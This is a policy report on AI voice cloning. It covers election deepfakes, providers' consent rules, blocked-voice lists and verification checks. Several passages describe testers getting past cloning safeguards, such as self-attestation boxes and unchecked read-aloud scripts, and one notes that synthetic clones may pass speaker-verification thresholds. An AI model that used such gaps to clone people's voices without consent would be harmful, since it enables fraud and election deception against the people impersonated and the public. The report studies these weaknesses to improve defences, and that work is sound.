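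A provider's refusal to clone a politician's voice without consent would still hinder the sponsors, but they can afford to try other providers, run an open-weight model or hire an impressionist. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks campaign advertising, counted 220 AI-generated ads through October 11, 2026, with $137 million spent on them, or about $620,000 per ad on average. Republicans and their allies paid for most of these. Democrats have used the technology too, most prominently Governor Gavin Newsom of California in videos mocking Donald Trump.

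### Effects on voters

The Slovak recording became famous because Šimečka's party lost. Robert Fico, who campaigned on ending military support for Ukraine, won the election, and many commentators linked his victory to the fake. *Beyond the deepfake hype*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, disputes that the fake decided the result and emphasizes politicians' role in amplifying misinformation. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues, by contrast, that such fakes played a key role in galvanizing disenchanted voters, but its summary calls the analysis speculative and hypothetical because of the data available in early 2024.

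The available figures suggest that the skeptics are right and the fake didn't decide the election, but they don't prove it. Fico's party beat Šimečka's by about five percentage points, or nearly 150,000 votes. AFP put the clip's audience on Facebook and Instagram at a little over 130,000 people, presumably counting some who used both platforms twice. Even if all of them had been Šimečka supporters who stayed at home because of the clip, he would still have lost. The recording also spread by Telegram and email, so its full audience was larger, but many of those who heard it surely disliked him already or, like Tódová when she first listened, found it ridiculous. To decide the election, the fake would have needed a far stronger effect than political messages normally have.

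That does not rule out a smaller effect. Nobody surveyed voters before and after they heard the recording, and there is no known comparable group that it didn't reach. According to the AI Incident Database, the earlier clip about beer prices "likely influenced public opinion", but the only evidence in its entry is that the clip was widely shared, which measures its reach rather than its effect on opinion.

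There is even less evidence about the American ads. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) cites a 2025 study in the Journal of Creative Communications, which found that people struggle to identify deepfake videos and that the videos affect their opinions. Daniel Schiff, a Purdue University professor who has studied thousands of deepfakes, told Reuters that disclaimers do not seem to prevent false ads from persuading voters. One reason, according to Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, is that the bad feeling from watching a public figure say something offensive can persist even in viewers who know the footage is fake (Walker, 2026, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*).

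Kreps, however, told Walker that Paxton might have done better to present Talarico's real quotes without AI, because voters of both parties distrust it and could hold its use against him. Neither claim has been tested in this race, and polls could hardly test them. Surveys that The Advocate cited in September ranged from a five-point lead for Talarico to a one-point lead for Paxton, so a shift of a point or two from an ad would be too small to distinguish from the differences between pollsters.

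Some of these fakes cause measurable harm, such as a stolen login or a lost donation, whether or not they change any votes. The fake of Khan had nothing to do with an election when it first appeared. Nate Persily of Stanford Law School thinks the larger harm is that politicians can dismiss real recordings as fakes. A provider that justified its safeguards only by the risk of a swung election would be relying on the least certain of these harms.

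### Why incidents cannot show how often safeguards work

The available counts do not show how many voice fakes there are, let alone what share of attempts a safeguard stops. Wesleyan's 220 ads include those with AI-generated pictures and no cloned speech. The AI Incident Database records individual cases of every kind of harm from AI, based on public reports, so it is better suited to finding examples than to estimating a rate.

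The most specific count comes from Surfshark, which sells privacy software and has an interest in public concern about deepfakes. *Surge in election-related deepfakes* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Surfshark found 235 election-related incidents in 46 countries, including 87 in the United States. The United States had 34 incidents from January to September 2026, compared with 28 in all of 2024. Surfshark collected the cases from news media and does not separate audio from video. Schiff's count is in the thousands, although not all of those deepfakes concern elections, which suggests how much the total depends on what is counted.

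News reports also cover some kinds of fake more than others. Among Surfshark's incidents with a known channel, social media accounted for 84% and news and broadcast media for 11%, while messaging apps, phone calls and websites made up the rest. That may partly reflect where fakes circulate, but reporters notice a public video far more easily than a voicemail to a foreign minister or a call to an elderly donor. Such a count is most likely to miss the kinds of fake whose victims have the most reason to keep quiet.

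A deeper problem concerns the attempts that fail. When a provider refuses to clone a politician's voice and the user gives up, there is no clip, no complaint and no news story. Incidents therefore consist entirely of attempts that got through somewhere. The number of reported fakes from a given provider depends on three quantities:

reported fakes = attempts × (1 − share blocked) × share of the rest that someone reports

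Suppose reporters trace ten fakes to one company, and these are half of all the fakes that got past its safeguard. Then 20 attempts succeeded. If users made 40 attempts, the safeguard stopped half of them. If they made 2,000, it stopped 99%. The ten news stories would look the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from them how well the safeguard works.

The problem is worse in practice than in the example, because nobody has publicly traced the fake to a company in any of the eight cases above. Every provider therefore has zero failures in this record, whether it has excellent controls or none.

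Providers could supply part of the missing information from their own logs. After the 2024 US election, OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had rejected more than 250,000 requests in the preceding month for pictures of Trump, Biden, Kamala Harris and their running mates. No voice provider appears to have published a comparable figure for requests to clone politicians' voices.

Even OpenAI's number can't show how often the filter worked, because it leaves out the requests that got through. A single persistent user can also account for dozens of refusals. Many of the refused users probably wanted a joke or were testing the filter. Some may have then made the same picture with another company's tool, but the refusal would still count as a success in OpenAI's log.

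A more useful disclosure would list refused attempts alongside the clones of politicians that the provider later found on its own service, and would count people as well as requests. It would also include the number of refusals reversed after a customer proved consent, since a control that blocks everyone can also produce a high total. Outsiders can better estimate how well a control works by making a known number of attempts and recording how many succeed, although testers may be more or less determined than the people behind the fakes.

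## Deciding whose voices and which uses the policy covers

Before a provider can count its refusals, it has to decide whom its policy protects, what to do when a voice's owner has neither given nor refused permission, and whether copying a voice is wrong in itself or only when someone uses the copy to deceive.

### Everyone, or only public figures

A rule limited to public figures might not have covered Monika Tódová, the journalist in the fake Slovak phone call. It would not have helped the American school principal whose athletic director used voice cloning to fabricate racist remarks by him. Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026) cite the principal's case in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, which draws on 569 recorded incidents, 1,067 reports from people in the United States and 2,221 Reddit discussions. They argue that attackers prefer people whose voices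 are useful and who can't easily fight back. A voice actor may have as much speech online as a star like Scarlett Johansson, but without her ability to go to court and get a platform's attention. Incident reports can't prove that attackers choose targets this way, but the argument is a good reason to give everyone the same basic protection.

An extra rule for public figures still makes sense, because it is easier to enforce. A provider can't recognize everyone's voice, but it can screen uploads for a limited number of people. ElevenLabs has a list of blocked voices called "No-Go Voices", which covered hundreds of politicians and celebrities according to the company's *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024).

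ElevenLabs has described the people on the list in different ways. Its help page *What are No-Go Voices?* refers to "prominent public figures", while its *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) lists public officials, political candidates, celebrities and other widely recognized people. A first-time candidate for a state legislature is a political candidate but hardly a prominent public figure. A definition based on public office and candidacy is easier to apply because staff can look up whether someone holds office or has filed to run. There is no equivalent record for celebrities, so the provider needs a rougher test for them and a way for people to ask to be added.

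### Permission or objection

A permission rule requires the owner's agreement before anyone clones a voice. An opt-out rule lets anyone clone it until the owner objects, which assumes that the owner knows about the service and finds the right form. The form may also not cover their case. For example, one of Google's complaint routes for people whose likeness appears in AI-generated content accepts complaints only about images and videos, so people whose voices appear in audio clips cannot use it.

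A new registry could let people make one declaration instead of dozens of separate objections. RSL Media, a nonprofit co-founded by the actor Cate Blanchett, launched its Human Consent Standard in May 2026. According to Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026), any individual can use it to declare, in a form that AI systems can read, whether those systems may use their voice, likeness or work. But the registry helps only with providers that check it, and somebody has to verify that the person making a declaration owns the voice. Each provider also has to decide what a missing entry means. If a provider treats it as consent, the registry becomes an opt-out list that most people will never have heard of.

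Requiring permission is the better default for voice cloning because honest customers can usually get it. For example, an author who wants to narrate her own book with a cloned voice can give permission herself. But a written rule is not enough. OpenAI's policy for its video app Sora required living people to opt in, yet users made deepfakes of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) describes the tighter controls that OpenAI then announced jointly with Cranston, the actors' union and talent agencies.

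### Imitation or deception

A customer might want a governor's voice to read a children's story, with a clear statement at the start that the voice is AI-generated. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) would allow this because it forbids impersonation only when the user hides it to deceive. ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (non-EEA)* (2026) would forbid it unless the governor had authorized it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) fall between these two. The *Prohibited Use Policy for Generative AI Services* from LANDR, which sells music tools, lists both deceptive impersonation and unauthorized use of a voice as violations.

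| Provider | Document | Rule on a real person's voice | What makes the use wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Terms, October 9, 2026 | Users may clone their own voice or one they are authorized to share | Lack of permission |
| OpenAI | Usage policies, effective November 20, 2026 | No use without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity"; separate ban on impersonation | Lack of permission combined with possible confusion |
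| Google | Generative AI policy, December 17, 2024 | No undisclosed impersonation of anyone, living or dead, in order to deceive | Deception |
| Microsoft | Limited-access rules for custom voices, introduced in 2021 | Customers apply for access, state their use and get the speaker's permission | Lack of permission, or a use Microsoft has not approved |
| xAI | Acceptable use policy, January 2025 | No violation of a person's privacy or right of publicity | Whatever the applicable law forbids |
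| LANDR | Generative AI policy, undated | No intentional copying without consent or legal right, to harass, or to hide that the voice is AI | Lack of permission, harm or deception |

xAI's rule relies on the right of publicity, a person's legal right to control the commercial use of their identity. This right differs between American states, so a customer can't tell from the rule alone what it forbids. LANDR's phrase "consent or legal right" could let a studio or an estate that holds rights to a person's voice clone it even if that person never agreed. Wubble, another music generator, requires explicit written consent from the person whose voice is cloned and specifically mentions public figures and celebrities.

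Google is stricter about voice cloning than the table suggests. Google Cloud's *Chirp 3* voice cloning documentation requires the speaker to record a sentence confirming that they own the voice and consent to a synthetic copy. OpenAI is also stricter in its voice products than in its general policy, since it tells customers not to request imitations of public figures at all. A company-wide policy has to cover essays, pictures and chat, where a ban on all imitation would rule out many harmless uses. That reason doesn't apply to a cloning tool, and its provider usually can't judge whether a use is deceptive anyway. For example, the man who cloned Biden's voice could have told ElevenLabs that it was for a comedy show.

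The deception test suits a company that can see the published clip and its audience. Under its *Impersonation policy*, for instance, YouTube considers whether a video is parody or satire and whether it features public officials or well-known people.

The policy must also specify who must follow it. ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) covers customers who use its models through resellers, other companies' products or an agreed offline installation. It also counts failed attempts as violations. Without this rule, a user could try to clone one blocked politician's voice after another without violating the policy.

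### The ElevenLabs change of May 2026

ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports in *Non-Consensual Voice Cloning Prohibition* (2026) that ElevenLabs dropped a distinction between public and private figures on May 21, 2026. It also reports that ElevenLabs shortened "explicit prior consent" to "consent".

ConductAtlas's own records contradict this. Its *Voice Cloning Without Consent Prohibition* shows a clause captured on May 11 that already covered public figures, celebrities and private individuals, so there was no distinction to drop. ConductAtlas captured the supposedly new wording on May 20, a day before the reported change. Its *Change record* (2026) for May 21 lists only a new item in the website's navigation menu, and that record is based on the terms of service, not the use policy. The most likely explanation is a tracking error, so the reported change is not reliable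 evidence that ElevenLabs' policy shifted.

ElevenLabs once protected private people more than public figures. In early 2024, it already banned impersonating private people without their consent, according to GZERO Media. But Fortune found that the company's website allowed clones of public figures such as politicians that "express humor or mockery", as long as listeners would clearly recognize the parody. In February 2024, after the Biden robocall, ElevenLabs began blocking clones of the voices of candidates for president and prime minister in the United States and Britain. By that autumn, it banned mimicking any political candidate or elected official.

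The consent rule is now the same for everyone, but enforcement differs because only well-known people are also protected by the blocked-voice list. ElevenLabs' older approach still appears in an undated help page, *Are there any restrictions on what voices I can upload*, which mentions only a ban on illegal or harmful use and a promise to review known infringements. A customer who read only that page could conclude that cloning a stranger's voice was allowed as long as the use was harmless.

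### News, dubbing and soundalikes

News organizations rarely need a new clone. They can report on a fake by playing it, and they can have somebody else read a politician's written words. From 1988 to 1994, when the government banned the voices of Sinn Féin representatives from the air, British broadcasters had actors speak Gerry Adams's words. Documentary makers want the real voice more than news organizations do. For *Roadrunner* (2021), a film about the late chef Anthony Bourdain, the director Morgan Neville used software to speak lines that Bourdain had written but never recorded, and viewers learned this only from interviews. A provider can reasonably require permission for documentaries too, along with a disclosure in the film.

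Dubbing is usually done with the speaker's permission. The actor Matthew McConaughey, for example, uses ElevenLabs to publish his newsletter in Spanish in his own voice. But a speaker who doesn't know the language can't check what the clone says, so permission for dubbing should cover only a faithful translation of an identified original. Otherwise a distributor with the right to dub an interview could add a political endorsement to it.

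Soundalikes are harder to cover because they may not involve copying a recording. In 1988 a US appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue Ford over an advertisement in which another singer imitated her. In 2024 OpenAI withdrew a preset voice called Sky after Scarlett Johansson objected that it sounded like her, although OpenAI said a different actress had recorded it. Purpose is a fairer test than resemblance, because a ban on every voice that resembles a celebrity's would punish people who happen to sound like one. If a customer asks for a named singer, or advertises the result with hints at her identity, the provider can treat the voice as an imitation even if it came from an actor or a text description.

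### Licensed voices of the living and the dead

ElevenLabs also sells access to famous voices, the kind its blocked-voice list is meant to protect. In its Iconic Marketplace, companies ask to use a famous voice for a particular project, and the person or their representatives can refuse. TechRadar's *Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey have licensed their voices to AI* reports that Caine's voice is available there, along with more than 25 others.

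Approving each project gives a performer much more control than signing a single agreement. Caine could accept a nature documentary and turn down a payday lender. The provider also has to block ordinary uploads of his voice, since a customer who could clone Caine from a film clip would have no reason to ask him. Consent doesn't remove TechRadar's objection that audiences have trusted Caine's voice for decades and a company could use that trust in, say, a chatbot whose words he never saw. A provider could address this by requiring separate permission for live conversation.

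Judy Garland, Maya Angelou and Alan Turing are also on the platform, though someone else made that decision without their consent. No recording of Turing's voice is known to survive, so what customers hear is presumably a reconstruction, and no one could check by ear or with speaker-verification software whether it resembles him.

A policy that covers dead people has to identify who may speak for them, and heirs sometimes disagree with the public or with each other. According to Biometric Update, OpenAI saw "strong free speech interests" in letting Sora users depict historical figures if their estates agreed. Bernice King, the daughter of Martin Luther King Jr., said "Please stop." For cloned voices, the cautious rule is to require proof of authority from the estate. The rule should also reject scripts that give a dead person opinions on current politics, because even an estate that can license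 the voice can't know what those opinions would have been.

### Politicians who clone their own voices

Jennifer Wexton, a Democratic congresswoman from Virginia, lost much of her ability to speak to progressive supranuclear palsy, a degenerative brain disease. In July 2024 she addressed the House of Representatives in her own words, using a clone of her former voice that ElevenLabs had made from recordings of her earlier speeches.

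Read literally, ElevenLabs' own rules would have barred her. In an update that autumn, the company announced a ban on mimicking "political candidates and elected government officials" without mentioning consent, and on the same page it celebrated lawmakers who had regained their voices. Staff evidently understood that the ban didn't apply to those lawmakers, but an automated filter or a new reviewer might apply it to them anyway, so the rule should state the exception.

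The process also needs an exception for legitimate customers whom its checks would block. An upload of a congresswoman's voice could match the blocked-voice list, and a patient whose speech has changed may fail a live comparison with her old recordings. ElevenLabs acknowledges on its *Safety* page that its safeguards sometimes block well-meaning users. Its October 2026 policy also requires government entities, which may well include a legislator's office, to get written approval before using any of its services. Someone at the provider must be able to verify such a customer by other means and record who may type for her and when the permission ends.

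Providers must also decide what a politician who has given permission may do with the clone. Wexton wasn't running for re-election, but if she had been, a campaign speech in her cloned voice would have broken ElevenLabs' 2024 ban on political campaigning. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* permit help with accessibility and with remarks that a person will deliver, but forbid anyone, including the candidate, to produce mass campaign messages such as robocalls. OpenAI's rule is better for a disabled candidate, who needs a voice at a debate more than she needs robocalls, though it is unclear whether OpenAI would count a clone's speech as remarks delivered by a person.

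A voice clone can mislead listeners even when the person cloned has consented. In 2023 New York's mayor, Eric Adams, sent residents automated calls in which his cloned voice spoke Mandarin, Yiddish and other languages he doesn't speak. A listener could easily conclude that he was fluent. A short spoken disclosure would have been a simple fix.

### The laws that set the limits

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 1, 2024, protects every individual's voice, famous or not, and treats a simulation like a recording. It can also make a company liable for distributing a tool whose primary purpose is to produce people's voices or likenesses without authorization. A general speech service that checks consent has a good defense, but a website offering a selection of presidents' voices without permission does not. The act exempts news, commentary, satire and parody to the extent that the First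 Amendment protects them.

The law firm Fenwick points out that state laws like this one apply only within the state and produce inconsistent results. The NO FAKES bill in Congress would create a national right over digital copies of a person's voice and likeness, and a way to demand their removal. The version introduced in April 2025 would extend the right for up to 70 years after death and make exceptions for news and parody. It was still a bill when Sharma and colleagues listed it in April 2026. Fenwick advises companies to begin where the bill overlaps with existing state law, for example by checking that their consent procedures cover the uses those laws regulate.

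In 2025, Denmark's government proposed letting anyone object to realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice, with protection lasting until 50 years after death and an exception for satire and parody. The law was planned to take effect on March 31, 2026. Parliaments can change both the text and the date, so a provider with Danish users should work from the current statute rather than press reports of the proposal.

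In September 2024, California passed two laws against election deepfakes. One restricted deceptive election content for up to 120 days before a vote and required labels on satire. The other made large platforms remove or label such content. Christopher Kohls, who had published a mock campaign ad in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire", sued. Within weeks, Judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", but left in place a requirement that audio-only recordings include a spoken disclosure. In August 2025 he ruled that the first law violated the First Amendment and that the second conflicted with the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what users post. These rulings come from a single district court and don't bind judges elsewhere, but they make similar laws risky to rely on.

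The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a proposal in Congress, would forbid knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates. ElevenLabs endorsed it in 2024. OpenAI also supports it in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), which was updated on October 20 and describes it as a bill.

None of these rulings requires a company to offer political voice clones. The First Amendment restricts governments, so a private provider may refuse satire that a legislature could not ban.

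### Satire and elections

The case for allowing satire is that requiring permission would let politicians block satire of themselves, since they won't license their voices to people who want to mock them. Human impressionists have never needed a politician's consent. In audio, the voice is often most of the joke. If the few companies with the best models all refuse to clone politicians' voices for satire, only people who can run a model themselves or hire a professional will be able to make parody of this quality.

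On balance, providers should refuse to make realistic voice clones of politicians without their permission, but should still allow satirical scripts. A realistic clone sounds just as convincing after somebody has cut off the title and the label, and the provider can't prevent that. Satirists could still write whatever they like and have an actor or a preset voice perform it. When a user asks OpenAI's system for an image of election interference, it returns a cartoon instead of a realistic photograph, which leaves room for social commentary. An obviously exaggerated voice might do the same for audio.

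People who want stricter rules near elections argue that a fake released just before a vote leaves too little time for a denial, as in New Hampshire and Slovakia. Delaying a joke by two weeks usually does little harm, but voters who stay home because of a fake can't vote after the election.

Free-speech advocates reply that political speech matters most in the weeks before an election, and Mendez preferred that critics answer deceptive speech with more speech. This argument is weaker against a private company, which isn't silencing anyone by declining to make a clone. A seasonal rule has more serious practical problems. It would have missed both the Rubio voicemails and the Khan clip, which had nothing to do with an approaching vote. A worldwide provider would also have to track hundreds of national and local election calendars, and with a 120-day window, some part of the world would always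 be inside one.

A permission rule that applies all year makes a special election ban on cloning largely unnecessary. The election calendar is more useful for deciding when to add names to a blocked-voice list. ElevenLabs says it expands its list as new election cycles begin. A provider that added candidates on the day they file their papers would protect the unknown ones before anyone had a reason to imitate them.

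## Checking that the speaker has consented

A provider that requires the speaker's permission has to check whether the customer has it. It can take the customer's word, ask for a recording of the speaker agreeing, have the speaker read a new sentence into a microphone, or have staff examine the customer's documents. Some providers combine these methods.

### Taking the customer's word

Self-attestation usually means ticking a box to confirm that the speaker has consented. It gives the provider grounds for closing an account later and may make a careless user reconsider. But it gives the provider no information about the person in the recording, and an impostor can tick the box too. This was the only consent check on the clone of Biden's voice used in New Hampshire.

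New systems still rely on the customer's statement that the speaker has consented. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a Turkish speech model from the company PatientDesk AI that can make an instant clone from as little as three seconds of speech. Customers must first state that the speaker has agreed, and the company stores that statement with the voice. The paper acknowledges that "only the user's statement of consent stands in the way of misuse". The company has no policy on public figures beyond requiring consent, and it plans to add a live check.

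### A recorded statement

Stricter providers ask for two recordings: the reference recording and one of the voice's owner reading a set sentence, called a consent phrase. Software can then check the words and compare the two voices. OpenAI's consent phrase is available in 16 languages, and the English version begins "I am the owner of this voice and I consent". OpenAI rejects any departure from the wording. The customer uploads the recorded phrase as a file and can reuse it for several versions of the voice.

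Google's Instant Custom Voice, which was in private preview in late 2025, uses almost the same sentence. Google limits both recordings to ten seconds and does not explain in its instructions whether or how it compares the voices. The customer receives a "voice cloning key", a string of text that represents the voice and works on several devices at once. Google asks for consent only when it creates the key, so that one check has to cover every later use of the voice.

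For its personal voice product, Microsoft has speakers state their own name and the name of the company that will use the clone. Both must match what the customer types into the form. This makes it harder for one company to reuse a statement recorded for another. OpenAI's phrase doesn't name the customer, so a recording an actor made for one studio would seem just as valid if another studio submitted it. None of these three phrases limits what the clone may be used for or for how long.

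A matching consent phrase is still much better evidence than a ticked box. A politician may have hundreds of hours of speech online, but is very unlikely to have said that sentence in public. But the provider can't tell from an uploaded file when somebody made it, or whether a person spoke the words at all.

Descript, which sells audio and video editing software, uses one recording both to confirm consent and to build the clone. Descript's *Create a custom voice clone* explains that the speaker reads a statement of consent followed by a few sentences about mountains, oceans and cities. Descript therefore doesn't need to compare two recordings or set a threshold for a match. An impostor who reads the statement in their own voice gets a clone of their own voice. However, the wording is always the same and an absent collaborator can send in a recording, so Descript has the same difficulty with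 files made elsewhere.

### A new sentence read live

A provider can guard against the use of old recordings by generating a new sentence and requiring the speaker to read it into a microphone immediately. xAI's *Custom Voices* announcement describes a two-stage version of this check. Software transcribes a passphrase as the speaker reads it, then compares the speaker embedding of that reading with the embedding of the longer recording. xAI says this prevents anyone from cloning a voice from a pre-existing recording.

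The passphrase in xAI's demonstration, "My voice is my key", doesn't mention cloning, so a person could read it aloud without knowing what they were agreeing to. OpenAI's phrase states the consent clearly but doesn't show that the speaker is present.

xAI's live check may also not apply to all its customers. According to the developer documentation, xAI's *Custom Voices*, companies with an enterprise contract can create a voice directly through the API. The only thing they have to send is an audio file, and the documented request has no field for a passphrase. Either xAI checks these voices in some way it hasn't documented, or it relies on the contract.

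Reading a sentence aloud can both record a speaker's consent and show that the speaker is present. *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), from Hugging Face, which runs the largest public library of AI models, presents a "voice consent gate" that works this way. For each session, a language model writes a new consent statement that names the cloning model, plus an everyday sentence with varied sounds. The speaker reads both aloud, and the cloning model starts only after speech recognition has matched the reading to the text. In the demonstration, the model learns the voice from that same reading. Hugging Face recommends taking the audio straight from a microphone. It offers the gate as sample code that developers can adapt, so the protection depends on developers keeping it in place.

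Resemble AI, a voice cloning company, compares the voice in a user's consent recording with the voice in their other clips. Its chief executive, Ahmed (2024), told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Zohaib Ahmed* that the company blocks users whose recordings don't match. He said of the sentences users must read, "Misuse of this can be easily detected by our algorithm." In *Our Commitment to Consent*, a post from later that year, he says the company built a speaker-verification model called Resemblyzer for the comparison. The company has also released the model to the public.

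PatientDesk AI uses a live check for its professional clones, which it fine-tunes on one to five minutes of speech. The speaker has 15 minutes to read a sentence chosen at random from about three million combinations. In one live test, the system rejected a different speaker within three seconds.

### What ElevenLabs' Voice CAPTCHA covers

ElevenLabs's live check, Voice CAPTCHA, compares an uploaded sample with a real-time recording of the user reading a newly generated script. ElevenLabs lists the check among its election safeguards but doesn't say which products use it, so a reader could easily assume that every clone goes through it.

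ElevenLabs' other pages mention the check only for professional clones, which are fine-tuned. *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes* states that professional cloning requires the check and mentions no such requirement for instant clones. The developer page *Verify PVC verification captcha* also covers only professional voice clones (PVC).

Professional cloning is not available on ElevenLabs' two cheapest plans, Free and Starter, according to the company's help pages. A price list from late 2025 shows Starter at $6 a month, with no professional clones, Creator at $22 with one, and Pro at $99 with one. The live check therefore applies to customers on the more expensive plans who choose professional cloning, which is slower than instant cloning. Unless ElevenLabs has extended the check to instant clones without updating these pages, those clones depend on self-attestation and the blocked-voice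 list.

The gap matters because ElevenLabs' instant clones sounded almost as human as real recordings in Lavan and colleagues' listening test.

The procedures compare as follows:

| Product | What the speaker reads | Live recording required? | Voice compared with the sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI custom voices | Fixed consent phrase | No | Yes |
| Google Cloud Instant Custom Voice | Fixed consent phrase | No | Not stated |
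| Microsoft personal voice | Consent phrase with the speaker's and company's names | No, but available | Yes |
| Descript | Fixed consent phrase | No, but available | Unnecessary, since the phrase is the sample |
| xAI, through its website | Passphrase | Yes | Yes |
| ElevenLabs, professional clone | Newly generated script | Yes | Yes |
| ElevenLabs, instant clone | Nothing | No | No |
| Resemble AI | Set sentences, including a consent line | Yes, as of March 2025 | Yes |
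| Alania-2, professional clone | Random sentence | Yes | Yes |

### Consumer Reports' test

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, published a study of six voice cloning services. *Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025) described the study to the Senate. The researchers picked companies that charged little or nothing and differed in their safeguards, then tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available audio. NBC Miami reported the prices and further results.

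| Product | Consent check | Result | Price of a clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Self-attestation | Cloned easily | $5 |
| Speechify | Self-attestation | Cloned easily | Free |
| PlayHT | Self-attestation | Cloned easily | Free |
| Lovo | Self-attestation | Cloned easily | Free |
| Resemble AI | Phrase recorded in real time | Check easily circumvented | $1 |
| Descript | Recorded consent statement | Harder to defeat, but not secure | Free |

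Published accounts differ on how many of the six companies had weak safeguards. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* counts four that failed to take basic steps because they asked only for an attestation. NBC counts five with safeguards that are easy to get around, because it includes Resemble AI, and calls Descript's safeguards "somewhat effective". But IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that Consumer Reports noted Descript's could easily be bypassed too.

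The result for Resemble AI is the most instructive because the company had a real check, and its chief executive had told the Senate 11 months earlier that it could easily detect misuse. The software confirmed that the voices matched, but not that the colleague was present.

The study used only one person's voice, so it can't show how often each check would fail. That person wasn't famous, so the study didn't test whether ElevenLabs' blocked-voice list would have stopped a clone of a president. Biometric Update's *'Hi mom, it's me'* reports that ElevenLabs, in its reply, listed Voice CAPTCHA among its existing safeguards. This is consistent with the test if the researchers made an instant clone, as the $5 price suggests.

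Speechify has since documented the clearest change. Developers who used its API to clone a voice once had to supply only a name and an email address as evidence of consent. According to Speechify's *Voice cloning consent*, the speaker now reads a single-use phrase, and software checks both the words and the voice. As of October 2026, the old method still worked for some existing customers, and Speechify had not announced when it would end.

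The change also may not have reached Speechify's consumer products. Students at UCLA's law school tested them in July 2026 for the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which is addressed to state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission. The website displayed a script for the speaker to read, but Speechify did not check whether the recording contained it. The only other safeguard was a box to tick. The testers cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had it deliver the message from the New Hampshire robocall of two and a half years earlier. The complaint was written to persuade regulators, but the test is simple enough for them to repeat.

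Speechify no longer offers clones for free. Paying customers usually leave a billing record, and Consumer Reports had recommended collecting credit card details for that reason. Nobody appears to have repeated the full test on all six services.

### Choosing a threshold

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 100,000 honest users and 1,000 impostors attempt a consent check, and the provider can choose between two thresholds for the voice comparison:

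| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False accept rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| False reject rate | 3% | 8% |
| Impostors admitted | 10 | 1 |
| Honest users turned away | 3,000 | 8,000 |
| Honest users as a share of everyone refused | 75% | 89% |

The higher threshold keeps out nine more impostors and turns away 5,000 more honest users. That could be worth it if the nine want to clone heads of government, but probably not if they want to prank their friends. At either threshold, most of the people refused are honest, so a provider that treated every failure as attempted fraud would usually be wrong.

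Allowing retries lets more impostors through and rejects fewer honest users. If everyone got three attempts at the lower threshold and the results were independent, about 30 impostors would get through instead of 10 (1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%), and only about three honest users would fail every time. Real attempts are not independent, because an honest user whose voice has changed since making the sample may fail all three.

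At ElevenLabs, users who fail every verification attempt must wait 24 hours or ask support staff for a review. ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice Clone* advises them to make the live recording sound like the uploaded audio, speak in a similar style and avoid background noise. An actor who uploads a studio recording and then reads the script into a laptop in a noisy kitchen could fail.

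Providers rarely publish their error rates. Saygili and colleagues report that PatientDesk AI's threshold produces 0.45% false accepts and 0.5% false rejects. They tested it on recordings of 13 people, which gave 2,460 pairs from different speakers and 84 from the same speaker. The false accept rate amounts to about 11 pairs. The false reject rate is harder to interpret because 0.5% of 84 is less than half a pair, and Saygili and colleagues don't explain how they calculated it. Even with no failures in 84 independent pairs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.5%. A provider should not expect either figure to hold for thousands of customers with different microphones.

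### Why the error rates leave out synthetic speech

A false accept rate usually measures how often the software accepts one person's natural voice as somebody else's. It doesn't measure how often the software accepts a synthetic clone of the target's voice. A clone is meant to reproduce the characteristics that a speaker embedding measures, so a better clone is more likely to match.

Saygili and colleagues' own measurements suggest this problem could be large. Their consent check passes readings that score above 0.45. In a separate experiment on voice quality, instant clones averaged about 0.65 against real recordings of the same speakers, and professional clones about 0.77. They don't specify whether both measurements use the same embedding model. If so, an average clone would pass the check comfortably.

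PatientDesk AI partly addresses this by refusing to synthesize any sentence currently in use as a challenge. This prevents customers from using its service to defeat the check, but they could still use another company's model. Hugging Face also acknowledges that its gate is "not foolproof" against synthetic speech.

A stricter threshold may help little if some impostors use synthetic speech. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 impostors in the example do, and that 40 of those 50 pass at either threshold. The lower threshold would then admit about 50 impostors in total and the higher one about 41. The higher threshold would still turn away 5,000 more honest users, but it would reduce the number of impostors admitted by less than a fifth.

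The provider therefore needs a separate test of whether the speech is live. It could run a passive detector on the consent recording, although Müller and Choong's detector did worse than usual on the most common type of open speech model. Hugging Face suggests also looking at information from the recording device. None of the providers compared here has published how often synthetic speech passes its consent check, and that figure would be more useful to outsiders than an ordinary false accept rate.

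A matching voice is weaker evidence of consent for a public figure, such as a senator, than for a private person who has never posted a recording, because recordings of public figures are easy to find.

### Human review

Staff can check facts that a voice comparison can't, such as whether a company exists and whether its contract with an actor covers the planned use. OpenAI and Microsoft approve customers before letting them clone a voice from a recording. On custom projects, Resemble AI works with companies to confirm that their voice actors have consented. Consumer Reports recommended that providers consider supervising cloning instead of offering it as a do-it-yourself product.

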